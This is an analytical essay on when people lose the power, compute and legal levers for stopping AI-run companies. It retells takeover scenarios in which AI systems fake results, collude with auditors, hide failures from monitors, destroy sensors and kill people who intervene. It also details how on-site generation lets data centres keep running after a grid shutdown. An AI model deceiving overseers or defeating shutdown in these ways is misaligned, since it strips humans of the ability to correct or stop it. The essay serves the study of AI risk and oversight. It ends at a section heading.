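# Points of no return for energy, compute and legal levers over an automated economy

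## Background: automated companies and the means of stopping them

An automated economy is one in which AI systems and robots do most of the production and make most of the business decisions. No country has one yet. A small literature describes how such an economy could gradually stop serving people, even if no single machine goes rogue, because companies run by AI come to deal mainly with one another. Newcomers to this literature usually ask why people could not then cut the power, seize the chips or change the law.

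Electricity, computing hardware and law are levers that people control and can use to slow, redirect or stop a company. Cutting off a company's electricity halts its data centres, robots and factories. Taking away its computing hardware halts the software that manages it. Law works less directly. A company can own land, hold money and enforce contracts only because courts recognise it, so a government can dissolve it, freeze its accounts or transfer its property.

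At present the levers mostly work. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system that runs only in data centres is a fairly simple technical job, but it may not be feasible once the system has spread across personal computers. Legal orders can also take effect quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July.

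That case involved one company and two known products. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list three assumptions behind a simple shutdown: people identify the dangerous activity in time, they can trace it to components within their reach, and interrupting it does not create a worse hazard. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Interruption could create a worse hazard once AI runs power grids, communications and finance, because switching it off could then disrupt civilisation, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Two stories from 2021 describe worlds in which these assumptions fail one after another.

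### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the first of these stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He credits an earlier version of the idea to the blogger Scott Alexander, who coined the term "ascended economy" in 2016 for a closed network of companies that operates without humans and comes to disregard their values. Critch's story has more parts, and he wrote several versions with the parts in different orders.

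In version 1a, researchers invent an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistants", software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can delegate nearly their whole job to it, including settling disputes among staff. The software spreads through almost every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives, while companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

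Automated companies negotiate and close deals faster than human-run ones, so a small economy develops among them. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything given raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies can now produce everything they need without input from any outside company. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

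Nobody in the story sets out to do harm. Each company roughly maximizes production in its sector, though its true objective is a large, opaque set of parameters left over from the early days of the software boom. People enjoy abundant cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies' trade, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they might have used to work out what was happening. Worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

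The courts can't stop the companies. US antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, which asks whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, for instance through higher prices, and these consumers are better off than ever. People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then the facilities are everywhere and heavily defended, people depend on them for basic needs, and nobody can stop them. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run down until humans die out.

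The banks and regulators do better in version 1c. Some banks automate themselves and keep pace with the transactions. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society benefits. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too, or decline in importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down and return to an economy built around people. The governments understand the request but refuse, because they find no way to do it short of civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

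Critch wrote several versions of the scenario to show that the details matter little. In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. A much faster version, in which autonomous online organisations trade in a new digital currency, takes about two years. He takes no position on which speed is realistic. Competitive pressure leads to the same outcome in every version. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach its end whichever agents carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who gets distracted catches up and it makes little difference who leads. If he is right, repairing or closing one company will not avert the outcome.

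Critch changed the ending in *TASRA*, which he later wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Critch and Russell, 2023). In this version, the harm begins at a turning point that the characters find hard to perceive. They are again "unable" to stop the companies, yet the story closes with humanity having to decide when and how to stop them physically. In the best case, people shut the companies down and live through decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst, they fight the companies with armies, or die before mounting a coordinated defence. "Unable" here seems to mean that people could stop the companies only by causing more harm than anyone would willingly accept.

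### Christiano's story

Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), posted a similar story in April 2021. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him of it. In the story, machine-learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and design the next generation of factories. They also invest money and help audit the books. Humans soon cannot judge a robot design or an investment argument on its merits, so they go by results, such as whether shareholders get paid, products sell and cities survive war games.

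Early on, some systems fake their results. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter based on revenue that does not exist. In one war game, the defending drones give up a city and corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine. People fix each of these faults by penalising fraud that is discovered later, installing more sensors and auditing the auditors. Training on the improved measures produces systems that ensure nothing ever looks wrong, including in the following year. As long as people can check the results, this is nearly as good as nothing being wrong.

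At one stage, people could still shut everything down. They understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what the machines are doing. But no country can do this alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and AI systems produce good forecasts of what would happen to the United States if it stopped and China did not. Life is also improving, with beautiful new homes and excellent products, and critics struggle to say what the harm is.

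Later, machines have built most of the communications network and most of the sensors, and regulation depends on surveillance and bookkeeping that no human can follow. Watchdogs still raise alarms. Some AI auditors report that there is no problem; others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but can never demonstrate it in terms a human would understand. People gradually stop reacting to the warnings. Then the systems for detecting trouble fail, and no report shows it. Machines disrupt communications, destroy sensors too quickly for anyone to notice, and seize data centres. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

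Christiano's story differs from Critch's in the order of events, and this matters for the levers. In Critch's version 1c, people know that something is wrong but find that acting would require too much sacrifice. In Christiano's story, people could act together for a while, but at that stage they have no proof that anything is wrong. When something does go badly wrong, their instruments no longer detect it.

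In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely route to catastrophe starts with AI spread throughout the economy, and AI systems doing most of the monitoring of other AI systems, before anything bad happens. He did not regard this arrangement as bad in itself. His optimistic futures also include it, and in them the AI systems could still disempower humanity if they all tried. But in those futures, people waited until they had good reason to be confident that the systems would not try.

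### Misalignment of a firm

Engineers usually call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers can test such a model, retrain it or switch it off. The word also applies to a company or a whole economy, where it means a lasting gap between what AI systems or AI-run firms pursue and what the people they ought to serve want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses "alignment" in this way for both AI systems and social systems, and points out that an economy can drift away from human interests while every AI system in it correctly follows its local instructions.

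Harm of this kind has precedents. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many different companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell cite it as a harm that nobody in particular was responsible for and that people could reverse afterwards. Their other example is the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. The comparison is loose, since people still run oil companies and can change their minds, but it does show that an industry can resist correction even when none of its machines are faulty.

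Cutting the power to the building that houses a model solves the problem if the fault lies in that model alone. If the fault lies in what the market rewards, competitors take over the orders of the firm that lost power.

### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues turned the worry from a story into a general argument, a version of which appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because these systems need people. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the country's output. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and their officials and police can refuse an order. People also steer these systems deliberately,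 by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this matters less than the systems' unnoticed dependence on people.

Cheaper machine substitutes for human labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence. The paper's nearest existing example is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and answers less to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Human influence could weaken without any AI system plotting it, as long as firms, governments and individuals keep choosing the more effective option. The economy may thrive throughout by the usual measures.

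People also cannot count on one system to correct another. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can still buy food, but they rely on the government for that income, and it no longer depends on them. Governments also hold most of the authority to use the levers, and a government funded by taxes on automated firms has less reason to switch those firms off.

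Critch and Christiano told their stories to illustrate a mechanism, not to forecast events. Christiano said that in his story alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, and he put the story around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In a 2024 passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Critch saw a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability falling in the 2030s. This figure is his personal judgement and can't be derived from the Production Web.

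In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to come true as written. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* in detail and objects that all its feedback loops make matters worse, with none in which alarm or organised opposition slows the process. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them and fight about it. Events in 2026 lend him some support. Perez records that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace AI development, and that a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress the same month, although Congress has enacted no general power to stop AI systems. The objection is weaker against version 1c of the Production Web, where citizens demand a shutdown and fail to get one. They make this demand after they have started to depend on the companies for survival,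 whereas Jedlička expects the conflict before or during the spread of AI.

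## What a point of no return is

Critch and Jedlička disagree about when people would resist, but both assume that resistance does no good after some moment. The usual definition of that moment comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), he defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

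Kokotajlo was writing about career plans. People choosing a degree or a job often ask how many years remain before AI takes over, and they usually mean AI in political control, giving humans orders and monopolising violence. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong date to plan around, because a plan that produces results only after the last chance to change anything is wasted, even if the takeover is still years away. That chance might disappear well before familiar milestones such as a four-year doubling of world output.

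In one of his three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Once a rival releases its agent, people can oppose it only with another unaligned system. The machines may need years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled while the first agent is still confined.

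Another example involves no superhuman AI. Weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy and growth is starting to speed up. Capabilities improve much faster than alignment, and the systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People have lost the political contest over restricting the systems, even though every switch for turning them off still works. This situation resembles the Production Web at an early stage, before any company has a defended factory.

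In the last example, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI breaks up or gets worse at finding the truth.

He builds on a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about existential risks in general. Ord advised people to focus on when they can still do something about a disaster, rather than when it happens. His example was climate change, where the effects come long after their causes.

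### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

In all of Kokotajlo's examples, the point of no return comes before a takeover, but it could also come without one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, such as the food supply, even if no AI system gains control of anything.

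A visible catastrophe also differs from a point of no return, because people can sometimes undo one, as they did the flash crash. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade loss of control by its severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their middle grade, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost. They reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes of the greatest severity, such as extinction.

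Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. They think society will probably reach this state, and they propose holding it there indefinitely without a loss of control, through monitoring, limits on what AI systems may do, and emergency plans. If that is possible, entering the state is not a point of no return, though people living in it could cross one without seeing anything happen.

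Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish several permanent outcomes, including extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, possibly in comfort, but never regain meaningful influence over the future. They also caution that if people have not recovered after some number of years, that does not prove they never will. So nobody can confirm a point of no return by waiting. Anyone who says one has passed has to explain why each route back is closed.

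### A date for a gradual loss

Many readers object that people usually lose influence gradually. They lose a little when a company hands its purchasing to software, a little more when a ministry does the same, and more again when the staff who remember the old procedures retire. If the loss is continuous, any single date for the point of no return is approximate and doesn't correspond to a particular event.

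Kokotajlo allows that people may lose control gradually over several years, and that the process may have begun years ago. His definition also contains a threshold, since he asks when people have "significantly" less influence than they used to. Even if influence falls smoothly, it will cross that threshold on some date, but two people who choose different thresholds will get different dates from the same facts.

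Climate scientists have made that choice openly. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues calculated the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees in 2100. The chance of success shrinks with every year of delay, and the atmosphere undergoes no distinct change when that chance drops below 67%. The date depends on the target, the required probability and the policy.

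The deadline depends heavily on the policy. The European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action*, which reported the same study, said it was already too late to meet the stricter 1.5-degree target by raising the share of renewable energy 2% a year, but governments that could manage 5% a year still had several years to start. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would delay the deadline by six to ten years. The union's chart of the results, *The point of no return*, also shows an outer limit, set by a hypothetical policy of ending all emissions instantly.

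Lever loss can be defined in the same way. Let p(t) be the chance that a group gets an acceptable outcome if it starts to use a given lever at time t and sacrifices no more than a set amount. The group loses the lever at the last time when p(t) is at least as high as the group requires. Nobody has a model that could calculate p(t) for an automated economy, so the definition can't be used to calculate dates, but it can help clarify disagreements. For example, two people who disagree about whether it is too late may have different levers in mind.

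The definition includes the word "last" because p(t) can recover. An online discussion, *AI timelines and points of no return*, centered on this possibility. The essay under discussion distinguished a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a soft one, when people could in theory turn them off but too little geopolitical will remains. Its author expected the soft point to come first and to be about as hard to undo. A commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today does not establish a point of no return. The author replied that he meant a state of affairs so captive that no independent will to govern is left. This reply meets the objection, but showing that no later government could be willing is much harder than showing that governments are unwilling today.

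A date is still useful for planning, because a government that needs years to act can plan better around a rough deadline than a general sense of decline. A single date is a good approximation when influence falls quickly compared with the time a response takes, or when one decision accounts for most of the fall. For example, one participant in the same discussion placed the point of no return in one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, at the decision to declare a misaligned system called Agent-4 innocent. If nobody had ever caught Agent-4, he would put the point earlier, at choices such as spending too little computing power on checking it. When influence declines slowly over decades, a range of years is more accurate.

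### Disempowerment spirals

The loss of influence can feed on itself. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes spirals in which a threat reduces people's capacity to deal with it. The paper uses the example of a city falling under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses, corrupts officers and builds a reputation that silences opponents, rather than defeating the police in a battle. Each success weakens the city's response, which makes the next success easier.

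They divide this capacity into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting a group to do it together). Christiano's story begins with damage to reasoning. In version 1c of the Production Web, people reason well enough, but implementation fails.

A point of no return can come long before the worst outcome because the effort needed to stop the threat grows while the capacity to stop it shrinks. People reach this point when their capacity falls below the effort needed, even though they may still have a great deal left. A country at war passes it when it has lost too much industry to make weapons, even if its army is still in the field and its government still sits in the capital. A member of a cult passes it when they become too isolated and dependent to leave.

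One spiral can have several thresholds. In a pandemic, people may lose the chance to limit the spread, then the chance to avoid a permanent economic setback, and then the chance to save key institutions. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt say that people usually can't pinpoint these moments, and conclude that it is better to contain small problems early than to plan for the endgame.

They admit that they have no rigorous argument that most existential risks work like this. In some of their examples, outsiders could help. Relatives can get a person out of a cult, and allies can send weapons. HIV, another example, destroys the immune system that should fight it, but modern drugs can often restore much of that system even late in the disease. A point of no return therefore holds only for the remedies available at the time. Humanity as a whole has no outside ally, but it may invent new remedies.

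### No return for whom, by which lever, at what cost

Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to someone. A lorry driver who steals his load is in full control of the lorry, while the delivery company has lost control of its delivery. Shareholders in an AI-run firm may pass a point of no return, after which they can no longer redirect the managing software, while a regulator could still dissolve the firm.

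A point of no return also depends on the lever. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models how a population's "adaptive capacity", roughly its ability to cope with new problems unaided, changes when AI does the work. Capacity has a stable high level and a stable level at zero, with a tipping level between them. Heavy use of AI can push capacity below the tipping level, and it then keeps falling to zero even if people stop using AI altogether. Apprenticeships, protected practice or deliberate retraining can still lift it above the tipping level, after which it recovers without further help. In the model, people can therefore pass the point of no return for switching off the AI while retraining still works. This is a theorem about an idealised population, and nobody has shown that real skills have such a tipping level.

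*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions, based on cost. Beyond it, no institution would find it rational to rebuild human expertise, because doing so would take large, sustained spending while competing with AI systems that already do the work well. The threshold depends on how fast AI progresses and how deeply institutions have delegated their work. It applies to "normal institutional processes", so a frightened government might still pay to rebuild.

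A group reaches a point of no return only when none of its remaining levers would work, alone or in combination.

### Four ways to lose a lever

People can lose a lever in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

| How people lose the lever | What happens when they try to use it | What might bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| It has no physical effect | The switch turns and the firms keep running | Physical access to the firms' equipment |
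| Nobody has the authority | Those who could act may not, or nobody obeys their orders | New law or an emergency power |
| It costs too much | The firms stop, and people suffer more than the holder accepts | Fallback services, or stronger evidence of danger |
| It works only if rivals act too | One country or company stops and the others carry on | An agreement that each side can verify |

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical from institutional control in *Who Can Say No?*. Technical control means that somebody could in fact stop the system, while institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. They find institutional control largely missing at today's leading AI companies, where outside evaluators can look and warn but not stop anything. Nobody outside the companies ever had this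 authority, so it has not been lost.

A switch that works but would cut off hospitals is a harder case. Suppose a grid operator can disconnect a district full of automated factories and has the legal right to do so, but knows that a hospital runs on the same line. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general situation, in which an organisation keeps its authority and physical access but finds it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The operator has lost the lever because using it would cut power to the hospital. A separate line to the hospital would restore it.

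Better evidence might also bring a lever back within reach. The operator won't cut the power if the factories are merely overcharging their customers, but may well do so given proof that they are about to exhaust the district's drinking water. A lever that is out of reach against a small harm can therefore be usable against a large one. But if the factories have their own generators, cutting the power would black out only the hospital. No amount of evidence would then justify using the lever, because it would have no physical effect on the firms.

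Some failures only look like lever loss. In 2014, as Chin and colleagues recount, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside them. Switzerland still had aircraft and the authority to fly them, and could do so again the next morning. OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-4o is less clear. The company withdrew the model when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. OpenAI was able to switch the model off. Its reversal shows how little inconvenience a company will accept when it sees no great danger, but is weak evidence of what it would do if it saw one.

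The dependence on rivals can look like one of the other failures when only one company is considered. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Each can halt its own work, so the lever has a physical effect. But halting alone would not slow the others, and the company could lose its place at the frontier. To a single company, the lever therefore looks both ineffective and too damaging to use, even though the companies still hold it collectively.

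People also disagree about how much a single country could do. According to the essay on soft and hard points, one G20 member could once have made banning superintelligence a priority, but this has become inconceivable. A participant in *AI timelines and points of no return* replied that China's leader could still demand negotiations and threaten nuclear war. If that counts as a lever, it belongs with those that are too damaging to use.

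### The timing condition

A lever that still works is of no use if people start too late to finish using it. Let V be the time when the problem becomes visible to those with authority to act, R the response time, and L the time when they lose the lever. The lever can answer the problem only if

V + R < L

People must see the problem early enough to finish using the lever before they lose it. They can see it clearly while a switch still works, then run out of time during a court case over using it. This condition is only a minimum, since a lever that people use in time may still fail for other reasons.

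V comes after the first sign of trouble. Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. Detection and enough understanding to convince the people in charge come before V, while the decision and its execution make up R. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the engineers did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. V therefore came in July for the company, and later for a government that heard about it afterwards.

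Each lever has its own R and L. A court order and a power cut take different amounts of time and stop working on different dates, so people may miss the deadline for one but still meet the deadline for the other. If they try the court first and fail, they have less time left to cut the power.

Some safeguards do not depend on V. Stock exchanges, for example, set in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts, so that nobody has to decide during a panic. A warning sign could trigger a similar automatic limit on AI-run firms before anyone understood the cause. The condition is then only that the limit takes effect before L.

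The three quantities also affect one another. Growing dependence makes L come sooner by making a shutdown more damaging, and it can lengthen R because officials have to arrange substitutes before they act. Stronger evidence can delay L by making people willing to accept more damage, but gathering it delays V. The firms also change in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "control lag", in which important changes to AI systems arrive faster than people can assess them and respond. A government caught in this lag may finish its response before L but find that the firms no longer work the way the response assumed.

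## Electricity: when cutting the power stops working

Electricity is the fastest of the three levers to use. Once someone with authority gives the order, engineers can disconnect a data centre from the grid in minutes. Keeping its computers off is harder, because nearly every large data centre can generate some of its own power.

### How a large data centre gets its power

A large data centre usually takes its power from high-voltage transmission lines through its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage. If that supply fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators then run until they need more fuel, often after a day or two. Engineers designed this backup system for accidental blackouts, but it works equally well when someone cuts the power deliberately.

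The biggest sites use as much electricity as a city. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in operation in November was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, whose computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis, came next with about 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its researchers find the sites through satellite images and permits, so a government could find them too.

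The site's own staff can cut the supply fastest, by opening breakers in the building. The local utility can open the breakers that feed the substation, usually from a distant control room. In an emergency, a regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across many utilities, can instruct those utilities to disconnect customers within minutes. A president or energy minister normally can't cut the power directly and has to order one of these organisations to do it.

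Such an order can come quickly. On 24 January 2026, as a winter storm reached Texas, the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), asked the federal government for emergency powers over data centres. It received the order the same day, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later, the department issued a similar order for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region.

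Both orders let the operators tell data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators, which would relieve the grid without turning any computers off. According to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026), the department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts (GW) of unused backup generation, more than thirty times New Carlisle's IT power. In an AI emergency, the same generators would let data centres keep running if the government cut their grid power.

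### Rules for cutting off large customers

Most customers pay for "firm" service, which a grid operator interrupts only when it has run out of alternatives. Cutting off these customers is called firm load shed. Michael Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects. His *Bypassing the Grid* describes Texas Senate Bill 6 of 2025 as a "kill switch" law that lets the grid operator ERCOT disconnect customers above 75 MW when the grid is under stress.

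The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a procedure for curtailing, during firm load shed, customers that take power at transmission voltage. Utilities must install any equipment the procedure needs before they connect the customer. The procedure covers only customers connected after 31 December 2025, and excludes critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities.

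Another provision covers new or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup generators can meet at least half their demand. When ERCOT has used nearly all its available reserves, it can have the utility order such a site either to run its generators or to reduce its load. A site with enough generators can therefore comply without switching off any computers. The law also sets up a voluntary scheme in which ERCOT pays large customers to use less power in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

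The rest of the country has no single rule. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for large customers. FERC asked them to address new services for customers who can reduce their use and arrangements for those with their own generators. The orders do not change any tariff by themselves, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026) notes that they also leave out Texas and every utility outside the six regions, and gives 17 August as the operators' deadline for a full response.

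Some operators already offer a faster connection to customers who accept interruptions. In June, FERC approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, to give large customers interruptible service for up to seven years while engineers upgrade the network, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). In PJM's region, a data centre that gets most of its power from on-site generators could also use interruptible service and avoid a long wait for upgrades, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster* reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted grid operators to take as little as 60 days to study customers who accept curtailment.

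These bargains give grid operators regular practice in disconnecting data centres. But they also reward companies for installing generators, because a company will accept such a bargain most readily if it can keep working through an interruption.

All of these rules are meant to protect the grid. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, the January order for Texas, describes an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand and shortages of electricity and generating plant. It also mentions "other causes", a phrase that a government might try to stretch, but dangerous software running on a mild day with plenty of electricity does not resemble the emergency described. Curtailment also ends when the shortage does, while officials who feared a data centre's software would want the centre to stay off until they understood the problem.

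Closer precedents include building codes that let officials disconnect a building's utilities to remove an immediate danger to life or property, although their drafters were thinking of fires and faulty wiring. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, can make cryptocurrency miners reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity company cut off miners altogether during a shortage. Utilities can evidently single out computing and cut its power when they have a legally recognised reason.

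### Behind-the-meter power

Cutting off the utility's supply has much less effect on a site with behind-the-meter power, meaning electricity generated on the customer's premises. Developers mostly choose it for speed. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), while Thomas reports waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia. He estimates that each gigawatt of AI data centre capacity can earn $10–12 billion a year, so developers will pay a great deal to avoid the wait. S&P Global puts the full cost of on-site power at at least twice the usual tariff for large customers.

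In mid-2026, Thomas counted 59 US data centres with plans to generate their own power. Together they accounted for about 90 GW, more than a quarter of the country's planned data-centre capacity. S&P Global similarly projects that on-site power will meet about a quarter of new data-centre demand by 2030.

Most of these plants do not exist yet. In mid-2026, only about 2 GW was running, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites near Memphis, and 60% of the planned capacity had only been announced. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists Cleanview's figures of 4.9 GW operating, 15.8 GW under construction and more than 115 GW planned.

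Some sites will have no grid connection. The Monarch campus in West Virginia and the Joule campus in Utah plan to generate all their power with thousands of gas engines. The engines can start in under ten seconds without outside electricity, so the sites could restart themselves after a shutdown. A gas plant in El Paso will supply a Meta data centre entirely off the grid for its first five years.

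Off-grid power ran into problems this year. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small off-grid data centre in Virginia that lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went down for days at a time because of power and cooling problems. The energy investor Jigar Shah expects that many of the announced plants will never be built. Amazon's cloud business wants to "get back to being grid-tied", according to Latitude Media's *Behind the meter generation is picking up traction*, and S&P Global expects most sites to move to grid power eventually.

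If the site later connected to the grid, the utility could cut off its grid power, but that might not shut it down. Thomas notes that the on-site plant can stay as backup. An ordinary data centre has enough diesel for a day or two, whereas a site with its own gas plant could run for as long as the gas flowed.

### Political reasons to leave the grid

Some advocates of off-grid power regard independence from government as one of its benefits. In *Tech Companies Need a Hedge Against Worrisome Grid Politics*, Fisher (2026) recommends off-grid power as protection against political hostility, including from a future president who wants to cut off data centres' electricity. Fisher, who directs energy policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the public anger at data centres is misguided. A government would need the ability to cut off data centres' electricity in an AI catastrophe,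 though Fisher was not writing about that scenario.

Fisher supports the U.S. Senate's *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (2026), or DATA Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. It would create a class of private electricity suppliers that serve only new customers and have no physical connection to the grid, even for backup. These suppliers would be exempt from the Federal Power Act and from regulation by FERC and the Department of Energy. The government issued its January orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, so it apparently could not give such orders to these suppliers. A supplier that later connected to the grid would lose the exemption immediately.

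Utility Dive reported that the bill would leave environmental rules, zoning and permits in place. The bill would lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passed it first. New Hampshire already exempts off-grid suppliers from its utility laws.

Politicians who want to restrain data centres are also pushing them off the grid. In February 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which aims to protect households from higher electricity bills. It would require new data centres of 20 MW or more to get their power off the grid, and would give existing ones ten years to do the same, according to Troutman's *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026). If it worked as intended, within about ten years no utility could switch off a large data centre.

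Other policies would protect households and preserve the ability to cut large customers' power. Oregon makes customers of 20 MW or more buy from state-regulated utilities for at least ten years and pay for the infrastructure they need. A draft White House agreement would have technology companies pay for all the new generation they need and allow curtailment when the grid needs it, though signing would be voluntary.

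### Other sites and shared buildings

Cutting the power stops a computer but doesn't erase its stored data. Thomas points out that a training run, the process that creates an AI model, can save its progress and resume after an interruption. A company whose model is also running in another data centre loses even less, because it can send its customers' requests there. To stop the model, officials would have to disconnect every site that holds a copy and has the hardware to run it.

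Those sites fall under different authorities. The three largest operating AI data centres are in Indiana, near Memphis and in Texas, where they have different utilities and state regulators. No US official can order a power cut in another country. Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find, and that together they can use a significant amount of power. Cutting the power is therefore most effective against work that needs a gigawatt in one place, and least effective against work that a company can divide among many ordinary buildings.

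A power cut is also indiscriminate. One data centre may run many jobs for different customers, so a hospital's records could be in the same building as the software that manages an automated factory. The utility measures how much electricity the building uses but not what the computers do with it, and its breaker turns everything off. Staff inside could be more selective if they cooperated and knew which machines to stop.

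Existing rules make exceptions for essential users. The January order for Texas did not apply to backup generators serving critical needs, such as defence sites, and Senate Bill 6 exempts certain critical customers from curtailment. As AI systems take over more essential work, the companies running them will have a stronger claim to similar exemptions.

In the Production Web, utilities are among the companies that automate, so an order to open a breaker would go to a control room run by the kind of software the government was trying to stop. Unless engineers kept a manual way to open the breaker, the order would work only if that software carried it out.

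### Fuel, permits and physical access

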